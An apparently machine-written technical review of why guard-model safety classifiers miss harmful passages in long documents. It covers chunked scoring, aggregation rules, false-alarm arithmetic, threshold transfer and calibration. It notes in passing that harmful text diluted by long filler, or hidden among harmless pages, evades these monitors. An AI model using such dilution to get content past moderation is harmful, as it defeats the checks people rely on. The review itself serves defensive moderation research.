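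The documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five guards. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The guards also judged chatbots' answers to these questions. Adding the documents to the question, while leaving the answer the same, changed 8.4% of those verdicts. Of 150 such changes that She and colleagues checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

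They repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, many of which sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of these changes were errors. The documents mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", which makes classifiers miss harmful questions but reduces false alarms on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues also found that most of their models raised fewer false alarms on longer inputs.

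The two studies seem to disagree about length. In She and colleagues' test, a single document caused most of the changes and raising the number to ten caused few more, so they doubt that length is the main cause. But in *LongGuard*, Llama Guard 3 lost recall steadily as the filler grew. Part of the difference may come from layout. She and colleagues put the question after the documents and labelled it as the question, so the guards could find it easily, while the passages planted in *LongGuard* had no such label.

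The main measure also counts changes in both directions, which can hide a growing number of misses. In Llama Guard 4 and Llama Guard 3, additional text made misses more common among the changes. The share of changes that were errors rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten for Llama Guard 4, and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3.

Dilution can't explain all the changed verdicts, however. Of 200 changed verdicts on answers that She and colleagues examined, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", so extra text apparently makes verdicts less stable as well as more lenient. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes somewhat, but for four of the five guards judging questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors. That instruction would also be useless to an archive, where the guard has to judge the documents themselves.

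### Planted passages and real documents

Harmful passages in real judgments and filings usually relate to the document's subject, while planted passages mostly don't. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by using Wikipedia excerpts on the same topic as the planted passage, which raised average recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random excerpts. Recall on real documents might therefore be slightly better, but the effect is small compared with a 50-point loss.

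The researchers also replaced the English Wikipedia filler with three other kinds of text. From the shortest to the longest inputs, the average recall of six models fell by 41 points in chatbot conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia text. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages per length, so the differences between fillers may be due to chance. But recall fell sharply in all three, which is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles. None of the filler was legal or official text, however, and most of it contained little that looked harmful.

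The larger uncertainty is whether the labels are right, because the study treats a harmful passage as harmful wherever it appears. That is reasonable for dangerous instructions but less so for quoted insults. If a guard model flags an insult on its own but doesn't flag a tribunal decision that quotes it, the model may have missed the insult because the surrounding text diluted it, or it may have correctly accounted for the context. Recall measured on planted passages doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

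## Combining chunk scores into one verdict on a document

Scoring a document in chunks keeps harmless text from diluting a harmful passage, but an aggregation rule must then combine the chunk scores into one score or verdict for the whole document. A common rule flags the document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This rule recovers much of the recall that guard models lose on long inputs, but it also flags many harmless documents, especially long ones.

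An inquiry report of 50,000 words will serve as an example. Cut into pieces of 256 words, it has 196 chunks.

### The main aggregation rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be the scores of a document's n chunks. The simple rules are:

- Any chunk flagged: the document is harmful if at least one score is above the threshold.
- Maximum: document score = max(p₁, …, pₙ)
- Mean: document score = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n
- Top-k mean: document score = the mean of the k highest scores
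- Noisy-or: document score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

At the same threshold, the any-chunk rule and the maximum give the same verdict, but the maximum also lets a user rank documents. Noisy-or treats each score as the probability that the chunk is harmful and calculates the probability that at least one chunk is harmful, assuming the chunks are independent.

With invented scores for the 196 chunks, the rules give very different results:

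| Rule | All chunks at 0.02 | One at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 60 at 0.30, the rest at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chunk above 0.5 | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.106 |
| Top-5 mean | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Noisy-or | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

A single chunk with a score of 0.95 moves the document's mean score by only 0.005, which is probably less than the ordinary variation between harmless reports. Sixty mildly suspicious chunks move the mean much more.

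Noisy-or gives the report 0.98 even when every chunk scores only 0.02 and nothing looks suspicious. The arithmetic is correct, because if each chunk really had a 2% chance of being harmful, the report would contain about four harmful chunks on average. If harmless chunks scored 0.001 instead, the result would be 0.18. Noisy-or therefore needs very accurate scores near zero, but that accuracy matters little when a user only compares each chunk with a threshold of 0.5. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) describes noisy-or as the more principled rule in general, but questions its advantages for sequences, where neighbouring steps are often correlated. Neighbouring chunks of a report are correlated too.

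Other formulas give a score between the mean and the maximum. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) discusses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. When r = 1, the result is the ordinary mean, and as r grows, it approaches the maximum. For the report with one chunk at 0.95, r = 10 gives 0.56. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of sound recordings, includes a weighted average in which each score is its own weight. This average gives 0.20 for the same report, close to the top-5 mean.

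### False alarms in long documents

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and that its errors are independent. Under the any-chunk rule, a harmless report passes only if all 196 chunks pass, so

share of harmless reports flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^196 ≈ 86%

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, the classifier still flags 18% of harmless reports. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 chunks.

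*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in detecting hidden watermarks in text. Taking the highest score from K windows amounts to running K tests, so the false positive rate can grow up to K-fold. The paper divides the acceptable rate by K to correct for this. For the report, 1% divided by 196 is again about 0.005%. This guarantees a false positive rate per document of at most 1% however the errors are correlated, but such a strict threshold will usually miss more harmful chunks.

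A threshold that works on short documents can fail on long ones. In a web-page test by Mendu and colleagues, Perspective wrongly flagged about 6.6% of non-toxic pages, using 500-character chunks and a threshold of 0.4 tuned on a development set. If each page had ten chunks and the errors were independent, the same settings would flag about 98% of harmless 50,000-word reports, because each report has about 600 chunks.

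Real errors cluster within documents. A company filing about horse breeding might trigger Perspective dozens of times, while one about road maintenance might never trigger it. If the classifier wrongly flags 9.1% of chunks in a tenth of harmless reports and 0.1% in the rest, the average is still 1%, but the any-chunk rule flags 26% of harmless reports instead of 86%. If it wrongly flags every chunk in 1% of harmless reports and none in the rest, the rule flags only that 1%.

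If the user requires several flagged chunks before flagging a report, clustering instead increases the share of harmless reports that are flagged. About 5% of harmless reports have five or more false alarms when errors are independent at a 1% rate, compared with about 10% when errors are clustered, including almost every report in the difficult tenth. If those difficult reports share a subject, the filter could remove nearly everything an archive holds on that subject.

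### Chunk size and overlap

Larger chunks give a classifier fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but they again dilute harmful passages with harmless text. Smaller chunks contain less context and create more boundaries that can split a harmful passage. With 256-word chunks, a 50-word threat at a random position has about a 19% chance of crossing a boundary.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, used them to score 73,089 peer reviews of conference submissions, mostly in computer science. Their toxicity classifier could take 510 tokens at a time, so they split longer reviews into 510-token windows that started 256 tokens apart. Any passage of up to 255 tokens appears whole in at least one window. They labelled a review toxic if any window was toxic.

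Under this rule, longer reviews have more chances to count as toxic, because a review of 510 tokens gets one window and a review of 1,500 tokens gets five. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity rose after 2017, apart from a temporary drop in 2021. If reviews also grew longer, the rule could account for part of the rise.

Starting a new window halfway through the last one nearly doubles the text the classifier has to process. Smaller overlaps add less. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), a study of document search, found that overlapping windows by about 10% or 20% increased the input by 10% to 26%.

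Overlap can also increase false alarms. If 256-word windows start every 128 words, the inquiry report has 390 windows instead of 196. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the any-chunk rule would flag 98% of harmless reports of this length. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share half their text, but it could not be lower than the 86% calculated for the original chunks, because the new set includes them all.

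### Chunked detection in LongGuard

Chen and colleagues tested the any-chunk rule on six guard models, using chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words without overlap. For each model and each of eight input lengths, they chose the chunk size, or no splitting, that gave the highest F1, separately for prompts and responses. They made these choices using 70% of their planted passages and tested on the rest.

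With these settings, the guard model first classifies the whole input. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program looks up the setting for the input's length and type, has the model classify each chunk, and changes the verdict to "unsafe" if the model classifies any chunk as unsafe.

Chunking raised the six models' average F1 from 0.649 to 0.820. The improvement was small for 256-word inputs (0.827 to 0.850) and large for 32,768-word inputs (0.402 to 0.794). Chunking also raised F1 when Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia filler with chatbot conversations (0.47 to 0.71), computer code (0.68 to 0.80) or Chinese text (0.57 to 0.74). It helped most with models that did badly on undivided text. Nemotron Guard V3's F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.83, while PolyGuard's rose only from 0.81 to 0.83.

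Most of the gain came from chunking itself. A single fixed setting reached 0.804, and choosing settings by document length and type and keeping the first "unsafe" verdict added less than two percentage points combined. An archive owner could probably use one chunk size for every document and lose little.

The method processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for the shortest inputs and 2.94 times as many for the longest. Any input the model initially judges safe may need a second reading in chunks, and each chunk presumably needs its own copy of the guard's instructions.

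A more serious problem is that the average false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%, although precision fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. Precision fell so little because more than half of the test inputs were harmful, which would not be true of an archive.

The F1 and precision figures imply that recall rose from about 53% to 84%. In an archive of 100,000 documents with 200 harmful ones, a guard with the original rates would find about 107 of the harmful documents and raise 16,900 false alarms. With chunking, it would find about 168 and raise 29,300, or about 200 more false alarms for each additional harmful document found.

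False alarms rose steeply with length when the chunk size stayed the same:

| Words in input | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 31% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| 4,096 | 44% | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| 16,384 | 64% | 49% | 39% | 30% |
| 32,768 | 75% | 58% | 45% | 35% |

With 256-word chunks, the rule flagged 14% of harmless inputs that fitted in one chunk and 45% of those with 128 chunks. Most false alarms in the longest inputs therefore probably came from the Wikipedia filler, although guard models had already screened it. The inquiry report has 196 chunks, so its risk of a false alarm would probably be higher.

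The false alarm rate rises more slowly with the number of chunks than it would if errors were independent. Between one chunk and four, each extra chunk added about a 2.6% risk of a false alarm. At that rate, the rule would have flagged 97% of the inputs with 128 chunks. The false alarms were probably concentrated in certain inputs and models.

False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. Judging by the figures, the filler alone triggered a flag in about a third of the longest inputs. The same kind of filler surrounds the harmful passages, so about a third of the passages the models missed would still count as detected. A person who opened the flagged chunk would find a harmless paragraph and might clear the document.

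### Quotations and harm spread over several chunks

Chunking can separate a quotation from the sentence that introduces it. If a tribunal reproduces 600 words of abusive messages, at least one 256-word chunk will contain only the messages, and the any-chunk rule will probably flag the whole decision.

Overlap makes this problem worse. Without overlap, a quotation of 511 words or more always fills at least one 256-word chunk. If a new chunk starts every 128 words, 383 words are enough. Another chunk may contain both the abuse and the tribunal's introduction, but a low score there cannot cancel the high score elsewhere.

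The simple rules cannot solve this because they use only the scores and ignore the order of the chunks. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) formally requires the rules it studies to give the same result when the chunks are shuffled. If chunk 41 introduces the quotation in chunk 42, that relationship has no effect on the result.

One possible remedy is to add brief context to every chunk, such as the document's title, the section heading and the last sentence of the previous chunk. This would add less text than a long overlap and so cause less dilution. Another is to have a more capable model reread each flagged chunk along with several surrounding pages. Neither would help if the classifier doesn't use context or if its definition of harm covers quoted abuse.

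Chunking can also hide harm that spans several chunks. For example, a report might list the ingredients of a poison in one appendix, the quantities in a table and the method in a witness statement. If each of these chunks scored 0.3, none would reach a threshold of 0.5. A top-k mean or noisy-or could combine this partial evidence, though noisy-or would work only if harmless chunks scored very close to zero. If each part looked harmless on its own and scored 0.02, no rule that uses only the scores could distinguish the report from a harmless one.

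Demeaning treatment of a group can build up over a whole report without any extreme sentence. A report with 60 chunks scoring 0.30 has a lower maximum than one with a single false alarm at 0.95, but its mean is four times as high. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) introduced a rule called noisy-and for a similar problem in microscopy images, where most of the cells showed the effect of interest. The rule's output stays low until the mean score approaches a learned threshold, then rises, so it would suit persistent bias better than a single threat.

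### RST-Guarder and the structure of a document

*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) uses the relations between segments of a text to combine their scores. RST stands for rhetorical structure theory, which represents a text as a tree. The smallest units are usually clauses, and relations such as cause, contrast and attribution join them into larger segments. A program called a parser identifies these relations.

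RST-Guarder first runs such a parser on a long input. An existing guard model then scores the segments, and the method combines the scores through hierarchical probabilistic inference, which calculates probabilities at several levels of the text. The method needs no additional training or data. Zhang and Wan report that it detects harmful content better across several benchmarks and guard models, with significantly fewer false positives. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, chunked detection increased false positives.

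A document's structure could help in scoring quoted text. Suppose a rule multiplies the scores of attributed text by 0.3. If quoted abuse in a tribunal's decision scores 0.9, and the parser links it by attribution to the words "the supervisor told the claimant", the rule would reduce the score to 0.27 and the decision would pass. But the same discount would let through a recipe for poison in a witness's statement, so the right adjustment depends on the kind of harm.

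The parser may also make mistakes on official documents. Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, found that leading parsers trained on the standard collection of English news text did not generalise well, even to other news. Court opinions differ from news in wording and structure. Zhang and Wan designed their method for long responses from language models, so their results don't show how well it would handle a court opinion.

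Research on another task gives some support for the general approach. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) improved the detection of factual errors in summaries of long documents by splitting the texts along discourse lines and using that structure to combine sentence scores. For court and company documents, headings, numbered paragraphs and quotation marks might supply some of the same information without a parser.

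### Rules learned from labelled documents

A developer can train a model to combine the chunk scores instead of choosing a formula. In multiple-instance learning, a model trains on groups of items, called bags, and only the bags have labels. Here each document is a bag and its chunks are the items, so people would only have to label whole documents. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (2017) used this approach to learn both the sentiment of each segment of a text and how to combine the segments into an overall prediction.

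The standard assumption in this field is that a bag (here, a document) is positive if at least one of its items (chunks) is positive. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that taking the maximum score implements this assumption directly but can make training unstable, because only one item in each bag gets credit for the result. The assumption also doesn't hold for every archive. If a chunk of quoted abuse scores as harmful on its own but the archive considers the whole decision harmless, then a negative bag contains a positive item.

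A more flexible method, attention pooling, learns an attention score for each chunk and converts the scores into weights with softmax, as a guard model does for tokens. It then classifies the weighted sum of the chunks' numerical representations. Dilution can therefore return at the level of chunks. For one chunk to receive half the weight in the 196-chunk report, its attention score has to be about 5.3 higher than the others. In a ten-chunk document, a difference of 2.2 is enough, so a model trained on documents of that length may not learn to produce the larger difference.

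Long documents also use a lot of memory during training. *MIL-BERT* (2026) handles any number of chunks with a fixed amount of memory, and cites an earlier system that could sample at most 100 passages for each example. That limit would leave out almost half of the inquiry report. Other methods let neighbouring chunks influence one another. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes one that smooths the representations of nearby items and another that compares every pair of items. In principle, a model of this kind could learn that one chunk introduces the quotation in the next.

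The model would need enough examples to learn how context makes quoted abuse acceptable. A "harmless" label on a 50,000-word court judgment doesn't show which sentence made the quote acceptable. Labels for a few hundred quoted passages might teach the model more than labels for the same number of whole judgments.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The any-chunk rule suits a search for rare passages that could each cause harm on their own, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user should set the threshold using documents of similar length and keep a list of the flagged chunks, so that a person can check two or three pages instead of 200. If a passage must be removed, deleting only that chunk, or only the dangerous words with a token filter, keeps the rest of the document.

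A top-k mean is a reasonable way to decide which documents people should read first, because a single false alarm raises it less than it raises the maximum. k should reflect how much harmful text the user expects. With k = 5, a report with one harmful chunk at 0.95 and the rest near 0 would rank below a report with five harmless chunks at 0.3.

A user could judge the character of a whole document by its mean chunk score or by the share of chunks above the threshold. Either measure would help distinguish a racist pamphlet from an inquiry report that reprints two pages of it. But both would be unsafe for screening files for dangerous instructions, because anyone could hide a harmful page by adding enough harmless ones.

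An audit that compares collections needs a rule whose result doesn't depend on document length. Under the any-chunk rule, an archive of long judgments could appear more toxic than an archive of short letters because each judgment has more chunks. Scoring one randomly chosen chunk from each document would avoid this, but it would measure how common harmful chunks are rather than how many documents contain one.

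## Carrying thresholds and confidence scores to a new domain

All the rules for combining chunk scores depend on a threshold or on meaningful confidence scores, and users normally rely on tests on other text for both. In recent studies, a classifier's ranking of texts often remained more reliable in a new domain than its threshold or its confidence scores. Resetting the threshold on text from the new domain usually helped. Most of this evidence comes from chat prompts and short compliance cases, so the errors could be larger or smaller on court opinions and filings.

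### From logits to a probability

Just before a guard model writes its verdict, it computes a number called a logit for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program can turn these numbers into a probability by keeping only the logits for the two possible verdicts:

P(unsafe) = exp(logit of "unsafe") / [exp(logit of "unsafe") + exp(logit of "safe")]

The probability depends only on the margin between the two words' logits. A margin of 4, for example, gives a probability of 98%. This measures how much more weight the model gives one word than the other, but it doesn't guarantee that 98% of texts with that margin are unsafe.

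### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the verdict the model gave, so a text with a 2% probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence. The calculation sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

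ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

ECE = 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.5 percentage points

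A low ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. In the archive of 100,000 documents described earlier, the classifier flags 1,178, of which 180 are harmful. Suppose its confidence is 95% in each flag and 99.9% in each "safe" verdict. Only 15% of the flags are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 80 points for flagged documents. But these make up just 1.2% of the archive, and nearly all the other verdicts are correct, so the ECE for the whole archive is about 1 point. An archive owner should also calculate the gap for flagged documents alone.

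### Nine guard models on chat text

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbot responses, at 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% for both prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 10% usually counts as poor.

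The same model could do well on one dataset and badly on another. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Among the prompt datasets, Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on the OpenAI dataset, while WildGuard had its highest there, at 33.8%. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both consist of chat prompts.

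Calibration may also depend on which chatbot wrote the text. WildGuard's ECE on responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) ranged from 9.2% for Qwen's responses to 37.3% for Koala's. Each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses, so some of this spread is probably chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the error to overconfidence. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, but were wrong more often than those scores imply. The Llama Guard models mostly erred by labelling unsafe text safe. An archive that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore miss harmful documents that the classifier confidently labelled safe.

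Overconfidence can't explain all of the calibration error, though. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone can't raise a model's ECE above its share of wrong verdicts. Llama Guard was wrong on 13.0% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful requests, but its ECE there was 32.6%. At least 19.6 points must come from bins where the model was right more often than its confidence implied. A correction that only lowers confidence would increase the calibration error in those bins.

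All the inputs were short compared with a court judgment. Liu and colleagues capped prompts at a length of 1,800 and responses at 500, probably counted in tokens. In a separate comparison of jailbreak prompts, the expected calibration error for those of 500 or more was similar to or lower than for shorter ones, but that range of lengths is too narrow to predict calibration on a 50,000-word report.

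### Twenty regulatory domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied text closer in subject to institutional documents. The detectors had to judge whether a described action broke a rule. The 20 domains include European and Californian data protection law, American health privacy law, the EU AI Act, rules on money laundering and cryptocurrency, education rules, and the content policies of companies such as Reddit. Each text gives a rule and a scenario in fewer than 512 tokens, and half of the scenarios break the rule.

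The audit covered several guard models, but its main results on transfer between domains are for the researchers' own probe, which uses the internal activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They fitted the probe and its threshold on one domain at a time and tested them on each of the others, for a total of 380 pairs of training and test domains.

| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
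|---|---|---|
| AUC (quality of ranking) | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| False positive rate, with a 5% target | 5% | 7% (median) |

Judging by the median, a typical move to a new domain did little damage. But at the 95th percentile the false positive rate was between 26% and 31%, so about one move in 20 produced at least five times as many false alarms as intended. The ECE at the 95th percentile was 0.40. Good results in the first domain do not predict which moves will go this badly.

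A classifier's AUC can stay the same in a new domain even when its threshold no longer works, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every text in the new domain, harmless or harmful, scores 0.2 higher. The AUC doesn't change, but many harmless texts that would have scored just below the threshold are now above it.

The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose despite Platt scaling, which turns scores into probabilities by fitting the slope and offset of an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted the curve using labels from one domain, and it matched that domain but often didn't match the others.

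The ranking result may also be too optimistic for real documents. All 20 domains come from one dataset with a common template, and deleting the rule from the text barely changed the probe's accuracy. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the probe detects general signs of a violation instead of comparing the scenario with the rule. If descriptions of wrongdoing sound alike in every domain, the ranking would carry over easily between domains in this dataset but perhaps not to documents outside it.

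Sadhu and colleagues did test two kinds of real legal text. On clauses from terms of service, some of them unfair to consumers, a version of the probe fitted on other datasets had an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Five other detectors, four of them guard models, ranged from 0.33 to 0.63. Guard models are not trained to find unfair contract terms, so this is only weak evidence about detecting harmful content. The second test used rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, but the researchers cut each ruling off at 512 tokens and call the result inconclusive. Both tests measured ranking, so neither shows whether the scores were well calibrated on legal text.

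The guard models' built-in thresholds were a poor fit for the compliance cases. Sadhu and colleagues compared each model's F1 at that threshold with its F1 after they had chosen a new one using labelled cases from the domain:

| Guard model | AUC | F1, built-in threshold | F1, ten labelled pairs | F1, all available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
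| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |

Twenty labelled texts were enough to get most of the improvement. Qwen3Guard already ranked the cases well, but its threshold was far too high for them. Even with new thresholds, the two lowest-scoring models did not reach an F1 of 0.667, which a program would get by flagging everything, because half of the cases break the rule.

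### False alarms on real users' prompts

A smaller change in the text can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors, four of which read a chat model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' prompts.

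One detector, MTK, flagged close to the 5% target on other Dolly prompts. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four chat models supplied the signals. The other detectors flagged between 2.6% and 30.4% of those prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the 5% target.

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could raise the false positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a threshold with fewer false alarms. With a threshold from the larger ToxicChat sample, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

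Thresholds also transferred better between the two sets of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them, so a similar collection is a better source of thresholds than a tidy one. All three sets consist of requests to chatbots, so they differ from each other much less than online comments differ from court opinions.

If harm is rare, an archive owner can limit false alarms without labelling anything. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of the documents in an archive where 0.2% are harmful. Even if every flagged document were harmless, the false positive rate would be 1% divided by 0.998, or about 1.002%. The owner can therefore choose a threshold using a random sample of the archive's documents, with some allowance for sampling error. This method does not measure recall, and a higher threshold may miss most of the harmful documents.

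### Short and long documents

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set thresholds for a different task, finding mistakes in medical summaries written by language models. One part of their system flags sentences that the patient's record doesn't support. They wanted it to miss an unsupported sentence in at most 15% of summaries.

To choose a threshold, they used a method called conformal risk control. For each candidate threshold, it finds the share R of n labelled summaries in which the system missed something, then adds a small allowance for the limited sample:

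n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 15%

The method picks the threshold that flags the fewest sentences among those that meet this condition. In tests on five datasets, using new documents from the same collection, it missed an error in an average of 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries, depending on the dataset. The average length of the source documents ranged from 8 to 359 sentences across these datasets, so the method can work on long documents as well as short ones.

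The guarantee holds only if new documents come from the same population as the labelled ones. Bedi and colleagues reused thresholds, unchanged, on documents of different lengths and in different medical domains. They found the results less reliable and advise using local examples in each new setting.

Length may be a problem partly because a long summary gives the system more chances to miss something, just as a long document gives a chunked filter more chances to raise a false alarm. But a threshold strict enough for long summaries would flag more sentences than necessary in short ones.

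Dilution is a further problem for guard models that read a whole document at once. Harmless text around a harmful passage can lower the document's score, so a threshold that suits a short input can be too high for a long one.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence by dividing every logit by the same positive number, T. It works in three steps:

1. The user collects labelled texts and records the model's two logits for each.
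2. A program finds the value of T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. Formally, it minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label).
3. From then on, the user divides the logits by T before turning them into a probability.

With T = 2, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 98% to 88%. A T below 1 raises confidence. The method never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 50%, so the model's verdicts stay the same.

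The labelled texts need to resemble the target. Liu and colleagues first fitted T on XSTest, which has 450 short prompts, and used the result everywhere. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's didn't change. On responses, MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They then fitted T on 100 examples from the training portion of the WildGuard dataset and tested it on the test portion:

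| Model and task | No correction | T from XSTest | T from the WildGuard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred examples of the right kind did more good than 450 of another kind, although the ECE on prompts remained high.

The best T may be very different after a shift. If verdicts with a margin of 4 are right 88% of the time on comments, T should be 2. If they are right only 60% of the time on court opinions, T should be about 10. No value of T would work in the archive where only 15% of flagged documents are harmful, because dividing a positive margin by a positive number leaves it positive, and every flagged document would keep a score above 50%. The correction for prevalence can lower scores enough, but only if the user knows the prevalence.

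### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It assumes that a model's answer to an empty input shows its bias toward one verdict, and it corrects later answers for that bias. The user first gives the guard model its normal instructions with a blank in place of the text. For each real text, the user then divides each verdict's probability by that verdict's probability for the blank and rescales the results to add up to 1.

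Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of "safe" and 9.5% of "unsafe". Suppose that it gives a real text a 30% probability of "unsafe":

- unsafe: 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16
- safe: 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77
- corrected probability of "unsafe": 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.77) = 80%

The verdict changes from safe to unsafe. In effect, the method lowers the threshold from 50% to 9.5%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe", so its threshold would fall to 0.5%.

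The trouble is that a blank text really is harmless. A 99.5% probability of "safe" may be a correct answer and not a bias that needs removing. The results fit this objection. Here is the ECE on four of the seven prompt datasets, before and after the correction:

| Dataset | Share unsafe | WildGuard before | WildGuard after | Llama Guard 3 before | Llama Guard 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
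| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 31% | 33.8% | 58.7% | 13.9% | 28.3% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8% | 39.0% | 14.5% | 21.7% |

Pushing scores towards "unsafe" helps when every text is unsafe but hurts when most are safe. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of most models, but that average gives an all-unsafe dataset the same weight as ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe. An institutional archive is far more like ToxicChat, and harm is probably much rarer there.

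When the models classified responses, the correction raised average ECE for seven of the nine. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input poorly represents inputs of several sentences, which is another reason to doubt that the correction would work on long documents.

A related method, batch calibration, replaces the blank with the model's average answer on a batch of unlabelled target texts. It treats a strong tendency towards one verdict as bias, even if that verdict is correct for nearly all the texts. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe examples, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. In an archive of almost entirely harmless documents, it could similarly mistake a correct tendency towards "safe" for bias.

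### Both corrections on unfamiliar formats

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods after the input format changed. It started with a small version of Qwen3Guard, whose ECE was between 2% and 9% on eight standard tests with prompts and responses, but between 39% and 49% on three less familiar kinds of input. One was a set of logs of AI agents carrying out tasks, and the other two asked whether behaviour broke a written policy.

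They then trained the model further on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Without correction, the model's confidence scores had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 30% on the three unfamiliar tests. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out examples of the training formats, reduced this to 18.5%, and contextual calibration reduced it to 15.3%. The corrected scores were still too unreliable to read as probabilities.

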